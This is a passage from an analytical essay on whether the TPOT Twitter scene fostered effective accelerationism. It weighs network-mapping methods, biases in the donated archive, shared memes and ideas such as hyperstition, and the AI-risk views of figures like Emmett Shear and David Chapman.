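To turn such data into a map, researchers use community detection, which looks for groups of accounts with more links among themselves than would be expected by chance. In one common method, a program first calculates how many links to expect between any two accounts, given how many links each has. In a network of 10,000 links, the expected number between an account with 100 links and another with 200 is about one, because 100 × 200 divided by 20,000 is 1. (The divisor is 20,000 because every link has two ends.) A real link between those two accounts is therefore unsurprising. Between two accounts with 10 links each, the expected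 number is only 0.005, so a real link is a much better sign that they belong together. The program then moves accounts between groups until no move would further raise the number of links within groups above the number expected by chance.

The program doesn't label the groups it finds, so a person has to look at the accounts in a group and decide to call it TPOT. Somebody also has to choose how finely to divide the network. A coarse setting might put TPOT and e/acc together in one large group of technology accounts, while a fine one might split TPOT into meditators, festival organisers and people who post about AI. Both divisions could be correct, but only the first would seem to show that e/acc was part of TPOT.

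Many of these methods assign every account to exactly one group, which is a worse problem for measuring overlap. If the program finds separate groups for TPOT and e/acc, no account will be in both, however many friends the two groups share. A researcher would have to use a method that allows accounts to belong to several groups, or count the links between the two groups and compare them with the number expected by chance.

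Know Your Meme reports that maps of Bluesky, a rival to Twitter, showed a TPOT cluster in early 2023, when Bluesky was still in beta. This is decent evidence that TPOT was a real network and not just a word people used, since the mapmakers could find it on a second platform. The maps don't help show whether e/acc's members also belonged to TPOT. Many of Bluesky's early users wanted an alternative to Twitter after Musk took it over, whereas Jezos said "thank goodness for Elon" because he thought Musk had made it possible to discuss forbidden ideas. Accelerationists who agreed with Jezos had little reason to move, so they could be scarce on a map of Bluesky even if half of them had been in TPOT.

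Nobody appears to have published a result on e/acc accounts from any of this data. The overlap between the two scenes is simply unmeasured.

Anyone measuring the overlap would first have to decide which accounts were e/acc. Searching for the tag, which Studio Dirt found in a growing number of profiles, is the easiest way, but it could miss some supporters. One commenter on *what is up with e acc*, a supporter inspired by Jezos, says they know many others on X who don't always use the label. The tag also became fashionable in 2023, so a search would mostly find people who joined too late to have influenced the movement's origins.

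### What donated data leaves out

TPOT members started the Community Archive to preserve TPOT's history, so people who are fond of TPOT are the most likely to donate. Someone who drifted from TPOT into e/acc in 2022, and perhaps fell out with old friends over AI, has less reason to donate. If there were many such people, the archive would be missing the accounts that belonged to both scenes.

Some of the best-known accounts are also missing. xiqo names eight, including Rao, roon, the writer Aella and @deepfates. Roon's absence is a particular problem because his likes and replies from 2022 could show how one of TPOT's most prominent AI researchers reacted to e/acc when it was new. The people who did donate also contribute very unequally. Of the 35 highest-rated stories that xiqo's software found in the archive, 18 came from Veeraswamy.

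Some gaps in the archive exist because people forgot to upload their data, not because of their opinions. A commenter on xiqo's article, who supplied the tweet that launched Fractal, admitted joining a hackathon for the archive but apparently never uploaded any data. The archive also includes tweets from people who never donated, because a browser extension sends it whatever tweets its users see on the site. xiqo has considered restricting the analysis to people who agreed to take part, which would remove some strangers but probably also some of the accelerationists whom TPOT members were reading.

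Uneven donation can also distort the map by hiding more of a person's links to one scene than to the other. The archive records a link if the person at either end has donated. If one in five TPOT members donates but only one in a hundred e/acc supporters does, an e/acc supporter who has not donated and has 50 mutuals in each scene will appear with about 10 links to TPOT and probably one or none to e/acc. On the map, this person will look like a TPOT regular despite having equal ties to both scenes. The same data could therefore leave out the people who moved from TPOT to e/acc and exaggerate how closely the remaining e/acc accounts depended on TPOT, and it is hard to say which error would be larger.

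### An invented example of overlap

Even with complete data, people could disagree about what the overlap meant. Suppose, hypothetically, that a researcher collects 10,000 technology accounts and finds that 1,000 belong to TPOT, 500 belong to e/acc, and 150 belong to both. Since one in ten of all the accounts is in TPOT, only about 50 of the e/acc accounts would be in TPOT if the two memberships were unrelated.

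| | e/acc | Not e/acc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TPOT** | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| **Not TPOT** | 350 | 8,650 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The overlap is three times what would be expected by chance. This is too large to plausibly be luck, since random draws would nearly always give an overlap between 35 and 65. A defender of the incubator view could add that 15 per cent of TPOT accounts support e/acc, compared with just under 4 per cent of the others, so people in TPOT seem unusually drawn to the movement.

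A defender of the neighbour view can point out that 350 of the 500 e/acc accounts in the same table, or 70 per cent, are outside TPOT, so it seems odd to call the movement TPOT's creation. The table also shows that 85 per cent of TPOT accounts do not support e/acc, which fits the view that TPOT stayed mixed. These figures are correct and compatible with an overlap of three times chance, which measures how strongly the two memberships go together. But neither that overlap nor the share of e/acc supporters outside TPOT shows how the movement started.

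The first figure also depends on which other accounts the researcher includes. Suppose 1,000 accounts are in TPOT, 500 are in e/acc, and 150 are in both. If the collection covered 100,000 accounts of all kinds, chance would predict an overlap of only 5, and 150 would be 30 times as many as expected. If it covered just 2,000 accounts that constantly posted about AI and odd ideas, chance would predict 250, and 150 would be well below that. A finding that the overlap is "higher than chance" therefore means little unless readers know who else was in the collection. The fairest comparison here is probably with people who cared about AI and startups but had no TPOT friends.

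### Why links from before May 2022 count for more

The 150 accounts in the overlap could have ended up there in very different ways. One person might have talked to TPOT friends every day in 2021, seen the e/acc joke on 1 June 2022 and passed it on to them. Another might have added the e/acc tag in the summer of 2023, become well known for mocking doomers, and only then attracted TPOT followers. TPOT may have provided e/acc's early audience if most of the 150 resemble the first person, but if most resemble the second, the overlap is largely a result of e/acc's success.

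Follow lists are poor evidence for telling these two people apart, because they normally show whom somebody follows but not since when. Likes are only a little better, since a person can like a tweet years after it appeared. Replies are the best evidence, because each one has a date and took some effort to write.

e/acc's early audience was also small enough for somebody to check by hand. A patient researcher could list everyone who replied to the founders between the launch and the release of ChatGPT, then look for conversations between those people and TPOT regulars from before 31 May. Deleted and missing accounts would leave holes in the list, but this would still be a far better test than counting tags in 2023.

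Early links could still be misleading, because someone who liked AI, startups and strange jokes in 2021 might have found both TPOT and the founders' Spaces without one leading to the other. If Twitter's software grouped similar people together, as Jezos believed, it could easily have shown the same user both scenes. A researcher would need to find people with the same interests but no TPOT friends, and see whether they took up e/acc just as readily that summer. If they did, TPOT probably made little difference to the size of the early audience.

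Statistics are not much use for the four founders, because an average can't show how four particular people met. A single exchange from 2021 in which @zestular and @BasedBeff first spoke to each other, in the replies to a TPOT member's tweet, would be better evidence than all the follow links from 2023. If such an exchange survives, it may be in the archive of whoever wrote that tweet.

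## Whether effective accelerationism took its style and ideas from TPOT

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) could have borrowed jokes and ideas from TPOT even if its founders had no friends there. People in both scenes used pseudonyms, told jokes that later became serious, urged each other to act without waiting for permission, and saw advantages in being hard to describe. Many other Twitter users did these things too. A shared habit suggests borrowing only if TPOT had it before 31 May 2022 and e/acc's founders couldn't easily have found it elsewhere.

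### What TPOT members thought was central

The list of TPOT lore that christineist compiled in October 2024 has nearly 200 entries. Many concern people's inner lives, including jhanas (states of deep absorption in meditation), nonduality, shadow work, Jungian theories, bodywork and "self healing". Others are about dating, clowning, festivals and shared houses. The list also includes Nick Land, effective altruism, existential risk and Miladys, but not e/acc or the word "hyperstition".

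christineist presents this as one person's compilation and links to more than a dozen lists by others, so leaving out e/acc could be an oversight or a matter of taste. But there was plenty of time to correct an oversight. The document invites contributions and links to tweets from July 2025, so somebody was still adding to it when e/acc was three years old. The list is less useful for dating anything. It records what a TPOT member remembered in 2024, and most entries don't show whether TPOT already had the joke or idea before e/acc began.

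xiqo took a more mechanical approach, starting with the 100 tweets that users of the Community Archive had quoted most. For each one, software collected the quote-tweets and their threads, then searched for other tweets with a similar meaning, including earlier ones that might show how the conversation began. After a few discussions had been worked through by hand as examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, rated and summarised them all and picked ten essential tweets from each. On a first look through the results, xiqo mainly found meditation and other inner work, community building, and attempts to explain magic and spirituality in materialist terms. AI came in through the "eigenprompt", a set of instructions for chatbots by eigenrobot, and not through any argument about speeding AI up or stopping it.

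The rating method favoured this result. xiqo wanted discussions that kept to one subject, developed over time, and were useful to the community or the world. By that standard, a long conversation about how to host parties would score higher than a cruel one-line joke about doomers, however many people had enjoyed the joke. The method also missed things that xiqo knew were important, so it could also have missed e/acc. christineist's guide to TPOT scored only 4 out of 10, partly because the software didn't read linked documents, and xiqo was surprised to find no discussion of jhanas. The archive's missing accounts and Visakan Veeraswamy's large share of the top discussions add to these problems.

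Still, one person's memory and a count of quote-tweets have different faults, yet both put inner work and friendship near the centre of TPOT. Both also describe TPOT as it looked to people who stayed, and someone who left for e/acc in 2022 might have compiled a different list.

### Pseudonyms, irony and Miladys

The shared use of pseudonyms is very weak evidence of borrowing. Scott Alexander and Mencius Moldbug were writing under assumed names years before either scene existed, and e/acc's founders had employers to worry about. Jezos told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he also wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or past achievements. He compared using a pseudonym to restarting a video game with everything he had learned the first time.

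TPOT members also used pseudonyms differently from Jezos. They went camping together, so plenty of people had met the person behind a handle. Jezos kept his two identities so separate that Forbes had to compare his voice in Twitter Spaces with recordings of Verdon's talks to link them.

Both scenes turned jokes into serious projects. TPOT members joked about a festival and then held one, while e/acc's founders took what bayeslord called a "joke label" and attached a theory of the universe to it within six weeks. When Marc Andreessen joined the founders' Space in 2023, he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", perhaps because listeners might otherwise have assumed he was joking. But this use of irony was familiar well before e/acc, and an academic book chapter, *Post-Authenticity and the Ironic Truths of Meme Culture* (Owens, 2019), had already discussed it.

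christineist's list does contain a possible echo of Jezos's puzzling phrase "tech Twitter schizosphere". It recommends a guide to writing an essay "the schizo way", which suggests that somebody in TPOT used "schizo" as approvingly as he did. However, the entry links to a tweet from October 2023, about 17 months after his announcement, so he can't have got the word from there.

The two scenes differed more in how they treated strangers. The list by christineist includes "practice good reply game" and "Liking a tweet before replying" near the top, and "Earnest twitter", "Cozy & whimsy twitter" and an essay on Buddhist right speech further down. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem", so that people would argue and eventually find the best answer together. Mocking opponents was common on political Twitter, so people could learn it without TPOT, though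 someone could also learn to joke among friends and then use the skill on enemies.

Miladys are cartoon portraits of doll-like girls, sold as crypto tokens from 2021, which many buyers used as profile pictures. christineist lists them, but a Milady on an early e/acc account would not necessarily be a sign of TPOT, because the picture could have come directly from crypto, where the portraits originated. No record of the founders using one has turned up.

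### Agency, companies and healing

The two scenes are closest in wording on the idea that people need less permission than they think. TPOT's phrase for it is "You can just do things," which is sixth on christineist's list of memes, ranked roughly by importance. In the March 2023 Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, Jezos told frustrated engineers, "You can just fucking quit and build a company." Later that year he told Fridman's listeners that they had the power to change the world, adding, "Here's permission."

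But the idea behind the slogan was already common in technology. In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova points to Peter Thiel's 2014 book *Zero to One*, which criticised people who expect the future to be better without a plan to make it so. An engineer who had read Thiel, or worked with people who had, could have arrived at Jezos's advice without seeing TPOT's version.

The scenes also differed on what people should do. Jezos told the Space that the "techno-capital machine" gives money to whoever adds something useful, so anyone who finds a way to be useful over the long term will be rewarded. He offered this as the meaning of e/acc's name, saying people should be effective at contributing to the machine. He told Fridman that companies are a better way to change the world than nonprofits, because a nonprofit stops working when its money runs out, while a profitable company sustains itself.

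In TPOT, doing things often meant bringing people together. One of the discussions xiqo studied most closely grew out of Rich's chart for community builders, which presented hosting as a way to increase agency. xiqo's archive is the kind of project Jezos thought distorts the market, because it relies on a funding proposal and an appeal to people who know philanthropies and research funders.

They disagreed about the self as well. Jezos said that discipline sets people free, because willpower lets them ignore small rewards such as scrolling through TikTok. christineist's longer readings include an essay on attaining "persistent self-love", whose author demands "deep okayness" for everyone. In the March 2023 Space, Amjad complained that rationalists like to experiment with sex and family life, lack structure as a result, and so want a world government to provide it. TPOT's lore includes "dating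 docs", a theory of couples and "clown sex", so his description would have fitted many of its members too.

TPOT was not hostile to ambition. xiqo credits the scene with providing co-founders and funding as well as friends, and says its emotional techniques help "smart and ambitious people" who would not otherwise have found them. In xiqo's account, people become more capable by healing and making friends, and then start projects. Jezos expected people to become so by quitting their jobs and serving the market. Both approaches could easily appeal to the same engineer, but Jezos's does not read like a copy of TPOT's.

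An idea that both scenes took up could come from a third party. christineist lists the "network state", the investor Balaji Srinivasan's proposal that online communities should grow into self-governing countries. A side note in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also praises the proposal, because many small states would compete for members and capital.

### Spiritual language

In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord describe e/acc as "having faith" in the process of adaptation and following the will of the universe. TPOT's lore is also full of religious language, including references to tantric Buddhism and the slogan "We are here to renew the sacred". But the two scenes used this language for nearly opposite purposes. According to xiqo, the most useful thing post-rationalists do is explain spiritual practices in materialist terms, often with metaphors from computer science. Jezos started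 with equations about heat and arrived at a purpose for the universe. He and bayeslord did not ask readers to meditate, pray or do anything else a TPOT member would recognise as a practice.

At least one of e/acc's grand phrases, "technocapital singularity", came from Land. It appears in the opening lines of "Meltdown", a talk he gave in 1994, according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a copy of a New Yorker article. Jezos's talk of faith may be more personal. He told Fridman that he had a "crisis of faith" as a physicist when he gave up on finding a few equations that describe the whole universe and turned to building machines.

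Asparouhova quotes an anonymous poster who urged people to build a family, a startup or a spaceship, and promised that "Existence will take care of the rest." That promise resembles something a meditation teacher would say, and it sounds as if it could have come from a TPOT account. But nothing shows where the poster picked up the tone, and one sentence is weak evidence of TPOT's influence.

### Illegibility

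E/acc at first seems to have learned illegibility from TPOT. bayeslord said that illegibility reduced e/acc's "attack surface", a computer security term for the places where an intruder might get in, and that as a result "The baby wasn't stillborn." xiqo similarly explained that old TPOT prized illegibility because a young scene "needed to incubate". TPOT also had the idea first, since Yudkowsky was already mocking the post-rationalists' vagueness in 2020.

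The rest of bayeslord's remark fits this explanation less well, because he or she said the founders had minimised legibility "unintentionally" and noticed only afterwards that this had protected them. If they had learned from TPOT that illegibility protects a young scene, they should not have been surprised when it worked.

In TPOT, by contrast, people valued illegibility on principle, and xiqo is still uneasy about undermining it. xiqo reasons that anybody with enough resources could already study the scene, because tweets are public, and that a community that understands itself can tell its own story. But xiqo hasn't decided whether it is good for outsiders to understand TPOT.

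The two scenes were also vague about different things. It was hard to tell who belonged to TPOT or what they had in common. Rao writes that the boundaries between Twitter's subcultures had hardened by about 2018 but were "still illegible". E/acc had a name, a launch date and ten numbered claims from the start, and later a tag that supporters could put in their profiles. People were confused about its aims, and Asparouhova reports that several responded to the launch by asking what e/acc was. But the founders wanted those people to join. Bayeslord praised illegibility but, in the same answer, was delighted that the label had gone viral, which a scene that values illegibility should try to avoid.

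The political scientist James C. Scott had already popularized the word "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State*, a 1998 book about governments that simplify society to control it. christineist includes the book among TPOT's longer readings.

In the *Notes* of July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord object to central control much as Scott did, but they use engineering terms such as "partial observability" and "low-order models" and never mention legibility. If they had got the argument from TPOT, they would probably have used the word "legibility", as TPOT does. bayeslord's remark came eight months later, by which time bayeslord could easily have picked up the word from followers in TPOT or from colleagues.

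Jezos seems to have reached his own version of illegibility through this engineering argument. In the March 2023 Space he said that regulators reduce variety so that they know "exactly how to put pressure on things". He applied this theory of markets to himself that December, after Forbes identified him, when he told Fridman that powerful people now knew "where to apply pressure to silence me".

E/acc may have taken the word "legibility" from TPOT, at least indirectly. The founders apparently discovered the benefits by accident and had a separate theory to explain them.

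### Hyperstition

VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* credits Land with coining "hyperstition". The theorists Avanessian and Hennig explain the word as a blend of "hype" and "superstition", and quote Land calling it a science of self-fulfilling prophecies. Land thought capitalism was especially sensitive to such prophecies because so much of it depends on confidence. For example, if enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and the bank will fail.

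Land also meant something much stranger by hyperstition. The Orphan Drift Archive lists four characteristics he gave it in *Catacomic* (1995): it is a part of culture that makes itself real, a fiction that works as a time-travelling device, something that intensifies coincidences, and a "call to the Old Ones". The Old Ones are ancient gods from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. In *Hyperstition*, an interview with Carstens (2009), Land spoke of "an alien order of time" that reveals itself through coincidences. In 1993 he had described capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human resources. In this version, people serve the prophecy instead of using it to get what they want.

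TPOT members made the idea of hyperstition much friendlier. mattiasinspace applied the word to Vibecamp. xiqo calls hyperstition a "very postrat" skill and applies the word to a tweet by visakanv that tells people to focus their time and energy on what they want to see more of. In *focus on what you want to see more of*, visakanv says he never particularly set out to make it his central tweet. While reflecting on it, he recalls a motivational talk by the guitarist Steve Vai, so the advice may owe more to self-help than to Land.

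Verdon also used the optimistic version of the idea. He told Fridman in December 2023 that the "doom mindset" is "hyperstitious", because people who believe in a bad future make it more likely. He said that people who believe in a better future, and in their own ability to bring it about, make that more likely too. He apparently stayed interested in the idea, as a later interview by Hsu, in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, includes an almost 20-minute chapter called "Hyperstition vs AI Doom".

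The resemblance to TPOT is striking, but the dates do not show who influenced whom. Verdon's remark is from December 2023, while mattiasinspace and xiqo were writing in 2024 or later. TPOT was already behaving this way in 2021, when its jokes about an imaginary festival began, but people can do that without having a word for it. E/acc had a direct route to Land, because swarthy pasted Land's writing into the first newsletter. Most likely both scenes got the word from Land or his readers and removed the monsters because they wanted to be hopeful.

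Verdon also stretched the idea of hyperstition further than TPOT did. Believing in a festival can help create it, because a festival consists largely of people who decide to turn up. Whether an AI system is dangerous, however, depends mostly on how engineers build and use it, and fear may make them more careful. "Hyperstition" refers to prophecies that come true, so the term makes it easy to forget that warnings can also prevent what they predict, as AI safety researchers hope theirs will.

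### The objection from Land's older readers

In the March 2023 Space, Andreessen tried to summarise Land for the founders. He said that intelligence began to grow in the system as a whole once people combined science, technology and financial markets a few hundred years ago, and that a modern company, made of people and machines, is already a crude AI. He thought Land might regard people as slaves of this process. Amjad agreed that for Land it might benefit an alien intelligence called capitalism rather than humanity. In describing e/acc, they kept Land's account of the process but saw it as beneficial. Capitalism was "this thing that keeps giving". "It's actually good," Andreessen said, and Amjad called that the "effective" part of effective accelerationism.

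Xenogothic thinks this removed the point of accelerationism and left only a "rebranding" of neoliberal optimism about markets. Xenogothic's accelerationism draws heavily on Mark Fisher, a critic who had belonged to Land's circle but moved to the left. Fisher wanted to encourage desires that capitalism creates but cannot satisfy, so that people would eventually demand something else. He did not want to speed up everything in capitalism.

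E/acc has no such goal beyond capitalism. When a YouTuber traced accelerationism's history, Garry Tan replied that e/acc was about technological optimism and human abundance, and that he was a moderate Democrat. Xenogothic had long suspected that e/acc was a "centrist accelerationism" and enjoyed seeing somebody admit it. Xenogothic's earlier essay *Nowhere Fast* (2023) compares accelerationism's fate to that of "postmodernism", which also lost its original meaning and became the name of a vague bogeyman.

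Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026), by a philosopher who has written a book on Land, makes a different complaint. Land wanted to attack human vanity, and came to admire capitalism because it might produce an intelligence that made people irrelevant. Andreessen, by contrast, wrote in his 2023 manifesto that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". Land has not moved closer to that position. At a party for him in San Francisco in early 2026, Grimes asked whether people could direct AI towards human ends or whether it would just eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that eating the universe was more beautiful.

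Xenogothic and Aeon's essayist both complain that e/acc left out part of accelerationism, the revolution for Xenogothic and human extinction for the essayist. The second complaint is fairer to Andreessen than to e/acc's founders, who already expected intelligence to leave biology behind. Land might have agreed with much of that, though probably not with their cheerfulness. Noys also sees more continuity, and takes e/acc as a sign of how persistent right-wing accelerationism has been. He says e/acc borrowed from Land and from science fiction, and saw a promise in the sentient corporations that are a nightmare in William Gibson's novels.

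None of these critics credits TPOT with making Land's ideas cheerful, and what e/acc was optimistic about also suggests another source. Its founders promised economic growth, new companies and a civilisation spread among the stars, which engineers and investors had wanted for decades. They would probably have said more about meditation if they had taken their hopes from the people on christineist's list.

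## Whether TPOT turned against AI safety or stayed mixed

Even if effective accelerationism (e/acc) took few of its ideas from TPOT, people in TPOT could have picked up e/acc's contempt for AI safety after ChatGPT made AI an everyday subject. Nobody appears to have measured whether they did. No poll of TPOT's opinions about AI or analysis of its members' tweets on the subject has turned up from any year up to 2026. Only a few people with some tie to TPOT said publicly what they thought, and most of them took the danger from AI seriously.

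### How to recognise a change of opinion

Someone who read TPOT every day might have seen far more mockery of doomers in 2023 than in 2022 even if nobody in the circle had changed their mind. Suppose 100 accounts each post about AI once a month, and 10 of them always mock people who worry about it. Mockery makes up 10 per cent of the circle's AI tweets. Then ChatGPT comes out, and nobody's views change, but the 10 mockers now post about AI 20 times a month and the other 90 post twice. Mockery now accounts for 200 of 380 tweets, or 53 per cent.

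TPOT could also have become more hostile to AI safety without anyone changing their mind. It had no entry requirement, so people who already scorned AI safety could have joined in 2023 while members worried about AI drifted away.

A better method is to list accounts that belonged to TPOT before December 2022 and compare what each one wrote about AI in the year before that date with what it wrote in the year after. Only the accounts that changed would show a direction. If 30 went from neutral to scornful and 12 went the other way, the difference would probably be real, because a split that uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred if both changes were equally likely. The researcher would then have to repeat the count for similar accounts outside TPOT, in case all of technology Twitter had shifted the same way.

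Starting from accounts known for posting about AI would also be a mistake, because it would leave out the TPOT members who mostly posted about meditation or dating and joked about doomers perhaps twice a year. If the circle's attitude changed, theirs should have changed too.

TPOT's initial view of AI safety is also uncertain. christineist's July 2022 guide for newcomers, written between the launch of e/acc and the release of ChatGPT, mentions "clashing subcultures" but not AI. A beginner's guide had no particular reason to discuss AI, but the omission suggests that newcomers that summer didn't need an opinion on it. The guide also suggests muting keywords to avoid unwanted topics, and a member who muted "AGI" the following spring could have missed most of the quarrel over AI.

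Burton also writes in The New Atlantis that a growing number of rationalists and their fellow travellers wanted to deal with personal crises "alongside global existential risks". If she chose "alongside" carefully, these people were still concerned about existential risks at this early stage and had added personal crises to their concerns.

### Emmett Shear

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, left the fullest dated record of anyone in TPOT's lore, but little connects him to the circle. The list that christineist compiled in 2024 includes the entry "Emmett Shear becomes CEO of OpenAi", which links to a CNN story. The entry is evidence that people in TPOT enjoyed the event, but it barely supports counting him as one of them. Shear also had a connection to the rationalists. Yudkowsky put Shear's name into the last part of a Harry Potter fan fiction, according to 404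 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*.

Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’* collected his posts from 2023. On 19 April he described e/acc, with heavy sarcasm, as a movement that "rejects reality" and does whatever is most convenient and lucrative. In June he praised Meta as in many ways the only company that took AI safety truly seriously, because it wasn't building the most advanced models. In July he called himself a techno-optimist who also thought human-level AI might be catastrophically dangerous.

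In August another user called doomerism "primitive". Shear replied that he was a doomer, and "basically e/acc on literally everything" except attempting to build a human-level AI. He compared such an AI to a pit trap with spikes, which people had to avoid while still heading towards progress. A search of TPOT's tweets for "doomer" and "e/acc" would count his reply on both sides, so classifying it requires reading it.

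He said in September that if AI research was moving at a speed of 10, a pause would reduce it to 0, and he would aim for 1 or 2. On 18 November he posted a chart distinguishing a doomer, who wants to slow research into AI's capabilities, from a "safetyist", who wants regulation to require safety and prevent bias. OpenAI's board made him interim chief executive the next day.

Emmett Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days (Williams, 2023, *Emmett Shear, OpenAI’s 3rd chief executive in 3 days*). When he took the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Sam Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Within 72 hours he had negotiated Altman's return, according to the introduction to an interview by Segan, *Emmett Shear on AI’s culture wars*. Journalists found an old tweet in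 which he preferred permanent Nazi rule of the world to a coin flip on "the end of all value". Gizmodo concluded that his fears seemed to have had no effect on OpenAI's direction.

In the second part of the interview, Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023), published on 19 December, Shear repeated that he had seen no evidence that the board and Altman disagreed about AI's dangers. His account agrees with what an anonymous source had told Dodds. Shear was willing to be named, but he arrived after the board had made its decision.

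By then he was also "not that into slowing down right now", because he thought human-level AI was still too far away. He was 90 per cent confident that general AI would arrive in four to 40 years. He said the time to pause was just before AI reached human level, when researchers could study something close to it with the best tools available. In September he had wanted to cut the speed of research by at least 80 per cent. This is the clearest recorded change of opinion by anyone in TPOT's lore, and it was towards less urgency. Running OpenAI for three days may have influenced this change, but he didn't say so.

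His estimates of the danger are harder to compare. In November 404 Media reported that he put the chance of an AI apocalypse at 5 to 50 per cent, and in December he gave a range of 1 to 50 per cent. But the December range assumed that AI had already become advanced enough to improve itself. The chance in that case should be at least as high as the overall chance, which also allows for such an AI never arriving. Either he had become somewhat less worried or, more likely given such wide ranges, he was speaking loosely.

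Two years later Shear was criticising much of AI safety research, though for unusual reasons. In a conversation published in November 2025 by a16z, Andreessen's investment firm, he argued that trying to control and steer AI is a fatal mistake. He wanted AI systems that care about people and can refuse harmful requests. His new company, Softmax, was studying this in simulations with many interacting agents. The discussion, which The Cognitive Revolution republished as *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, also covered the moral status of advanced AI.

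He still thought that getting the approach wrong could be catastrophic, so this wasn't a conversion to e/acc. He had expressed some of the same thinking in December 2023, when he told Mercury that alignment can't be tacked on at the end and that the right answer would look like a "machine bodhisattva". (In Buddhism, a bodhisattva seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings.) Someone with no connection to TPOT could have used that phrase, but people in TPOT would have liked it.

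### David Chapman and the less documented figures

David Chapman is much more clearly part of TPOT's history. Burton names him among the leading post-rationalist bloggers, and christineist lists him, two of his websites and his essay on how "geeks, mops and sociopaths" shape a subculture. If post-rationalism led people to dismiss the danger from AI, Chapman would probably dismiss it too.

In early 2023 Chapman published a free online book that argues for nearly the opposite. He wrote that AI might end the world, but would more likely destroy people's ability to understand the world and so to act in it. Governments would do things that made no sense to their own leaders, and companies would follow strategies that none of their employees could explain. In one of his scenarios, software that is very good at holding people's attention provokes them into political conflicts that end in a world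 war. He said people had worked out a few dozen reasonably detailed bad scenarios and none that ended well. He thought people should shut AI down unless somebody found a specific path to a good outcome.

Chapman was also critical of AI safety. He thought it focused on the most extreme scenarios, and AI ethics on unfair treatment by present systems, and that neither had proposed much that was likely to work. His own suggestions included stricter rules on collecting data and treating AI-generated content as a hazard to consumers. But he accepted that extinction was possible and wanted far more than a six-month pause, so counting every critic of AI safety research as hostile to AI safety would group him with Jezos.

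Shear disagreed with Yudkowsky on similar grounds. He told Mercury that Yudkowsky thinks like a mathematician, who wants the exact solution before starting, whereas an engineer builds a small bridge that works and then a longer one. bayeslord had praised "reliability engineering" in a similar spirit. But Shear added that Yudkowsky was right about superintelligence, where the dynamics change in ways that are hard to predict and "a little terrifying", and bayeslord made no such concession. Post-rationalists had long distrusted formulas for finding the truth, and roon liked that about them. Perhaps some of them rejected the rationalists' way of dealing with AI but still feared AI itself. Three people are not enough to establish this, and including Shear weakens the evidence further.

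There is much less evidence about others. christineist's list includes the writer Aella's polls and her "showering arc". In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke groups her with the "PLZDONTKILLUS crowd", on the opposite side from Andreessen and Verdon. This is a critic's description of her position, and it doesn't show whether she had ever held a different one.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI and became known for his descriptions of jhana, appears on the list for tweets about happiness and about talking to the different parts of oneself. Qiaochu Yuan, whose entry is called "QC being QC", had written for years on LessWrong, where he complained of becoming averse to every technique he tried from the Center for Applied Rationality. No dated statement by either of them on AI risk has turned up. Cammarata's work at OpenAI doesn't show that he was relaxed about AI, since roon also worked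 there and endorsed the statement on extinction risk. Nor does Yuan's aversion to the rationalists' techniques show that he stopped worrying, since Chapman shared many of the post-rationalists' objections and wanted to shut AI down.

These examples are enough to refute the claim that TPOT as a whole turned against AI safety, but they don't show how common any opinion was. Even if half of TPOT scorned AI safety, there would be a one in eight chance that none of three randomly chosen members did. Shear, Chapman and Aella also aren't a random sample. They are known partly because they write under their own names or have large followings. They said most of this after ChatGPT came out, so there is too little from before then to show whether even their own views changed.

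### People who changed sides

There is no known record of a person moving from TPOT to e/acc, or of a TPOT account adopting the e/acc label, though some may well have done so. Twitter shows a user's current display name on all their old tweets, so someone who added "e/acc" in 2023 and removed it a year later would leave no sign of it unless somebody had taken a screenshot or saved a copy. Journalists recorded when Andreessen and Garry Tan used the tag, but had no reason to do the same for small pseudonymous accounts.

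Finding such an account would also be weaker evidence than it seems. When Segan asked Shear why Tan had the tag in his username, Shear answered that investors like Tan enjoyed technology and disliked regulation but had no strong opinions about AI in particular. Shear thought the label had by then come to mean ordinary optimism about technology, and he joked that he was now an e/acc himself.

There is a little more evidence of e/accs moving towards concern about AI. Shear told Segan that he had watched e/accs reach the point of thinking "Wait a second. Oh, oops." His explanation was that the original e/accs and the effective altruists who worried about AI agreed that AI would reach human level and then keep improving itself, with no obvious limit. They disagreed only about whether it would be bad if the result replaced humanity. An e/acc of this kind could therefore become a doomer by changing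 one value judgement, while an investor who thought AI was just another useful technology would first have to change their mind about how powerful it could become.

Shear named no one who had defected from e/acc and gave no dates. His one example was Yudkowsky, who in 2001 was telling the Extropians' mailing list that people had to build a "machine god", and later realised that it would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky can't have defected from a movement that began 21 years later. Shear's description of the original e/accs is also disputable, because Jezos does not expect AI to kill everyone. If Jezos is typical, a convert would have to change a belief about the facts as well.

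The evidence here lacks first-person accounts of a change of mind like Borretti (2026), *The Education of a Doomer*. Borretti wrote in September 2026 that readers might have noticed the change on Twitter, from "generally optimistic and excited about AI" to "extremely concerned". For each subject, including economics, alignment and control, the essay gives the old belief and the reasons for it, then explains what changed. Nothing connects Borretti with TPOT or e/acc, so the essay doesn't show anyone moving between them. A similar essay by someone who had joined e/acc from TPOT in 2022 would be better evidence than most of what this section has.

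### Whether a mixed circle can still make mockery respectable

Defenders of the incubator view can accept that opinion in TPOT was mixed but argue that this made no difference. A group can make it respectable to mock safety advocates even if few of its members do so, as long as the rest don't object.

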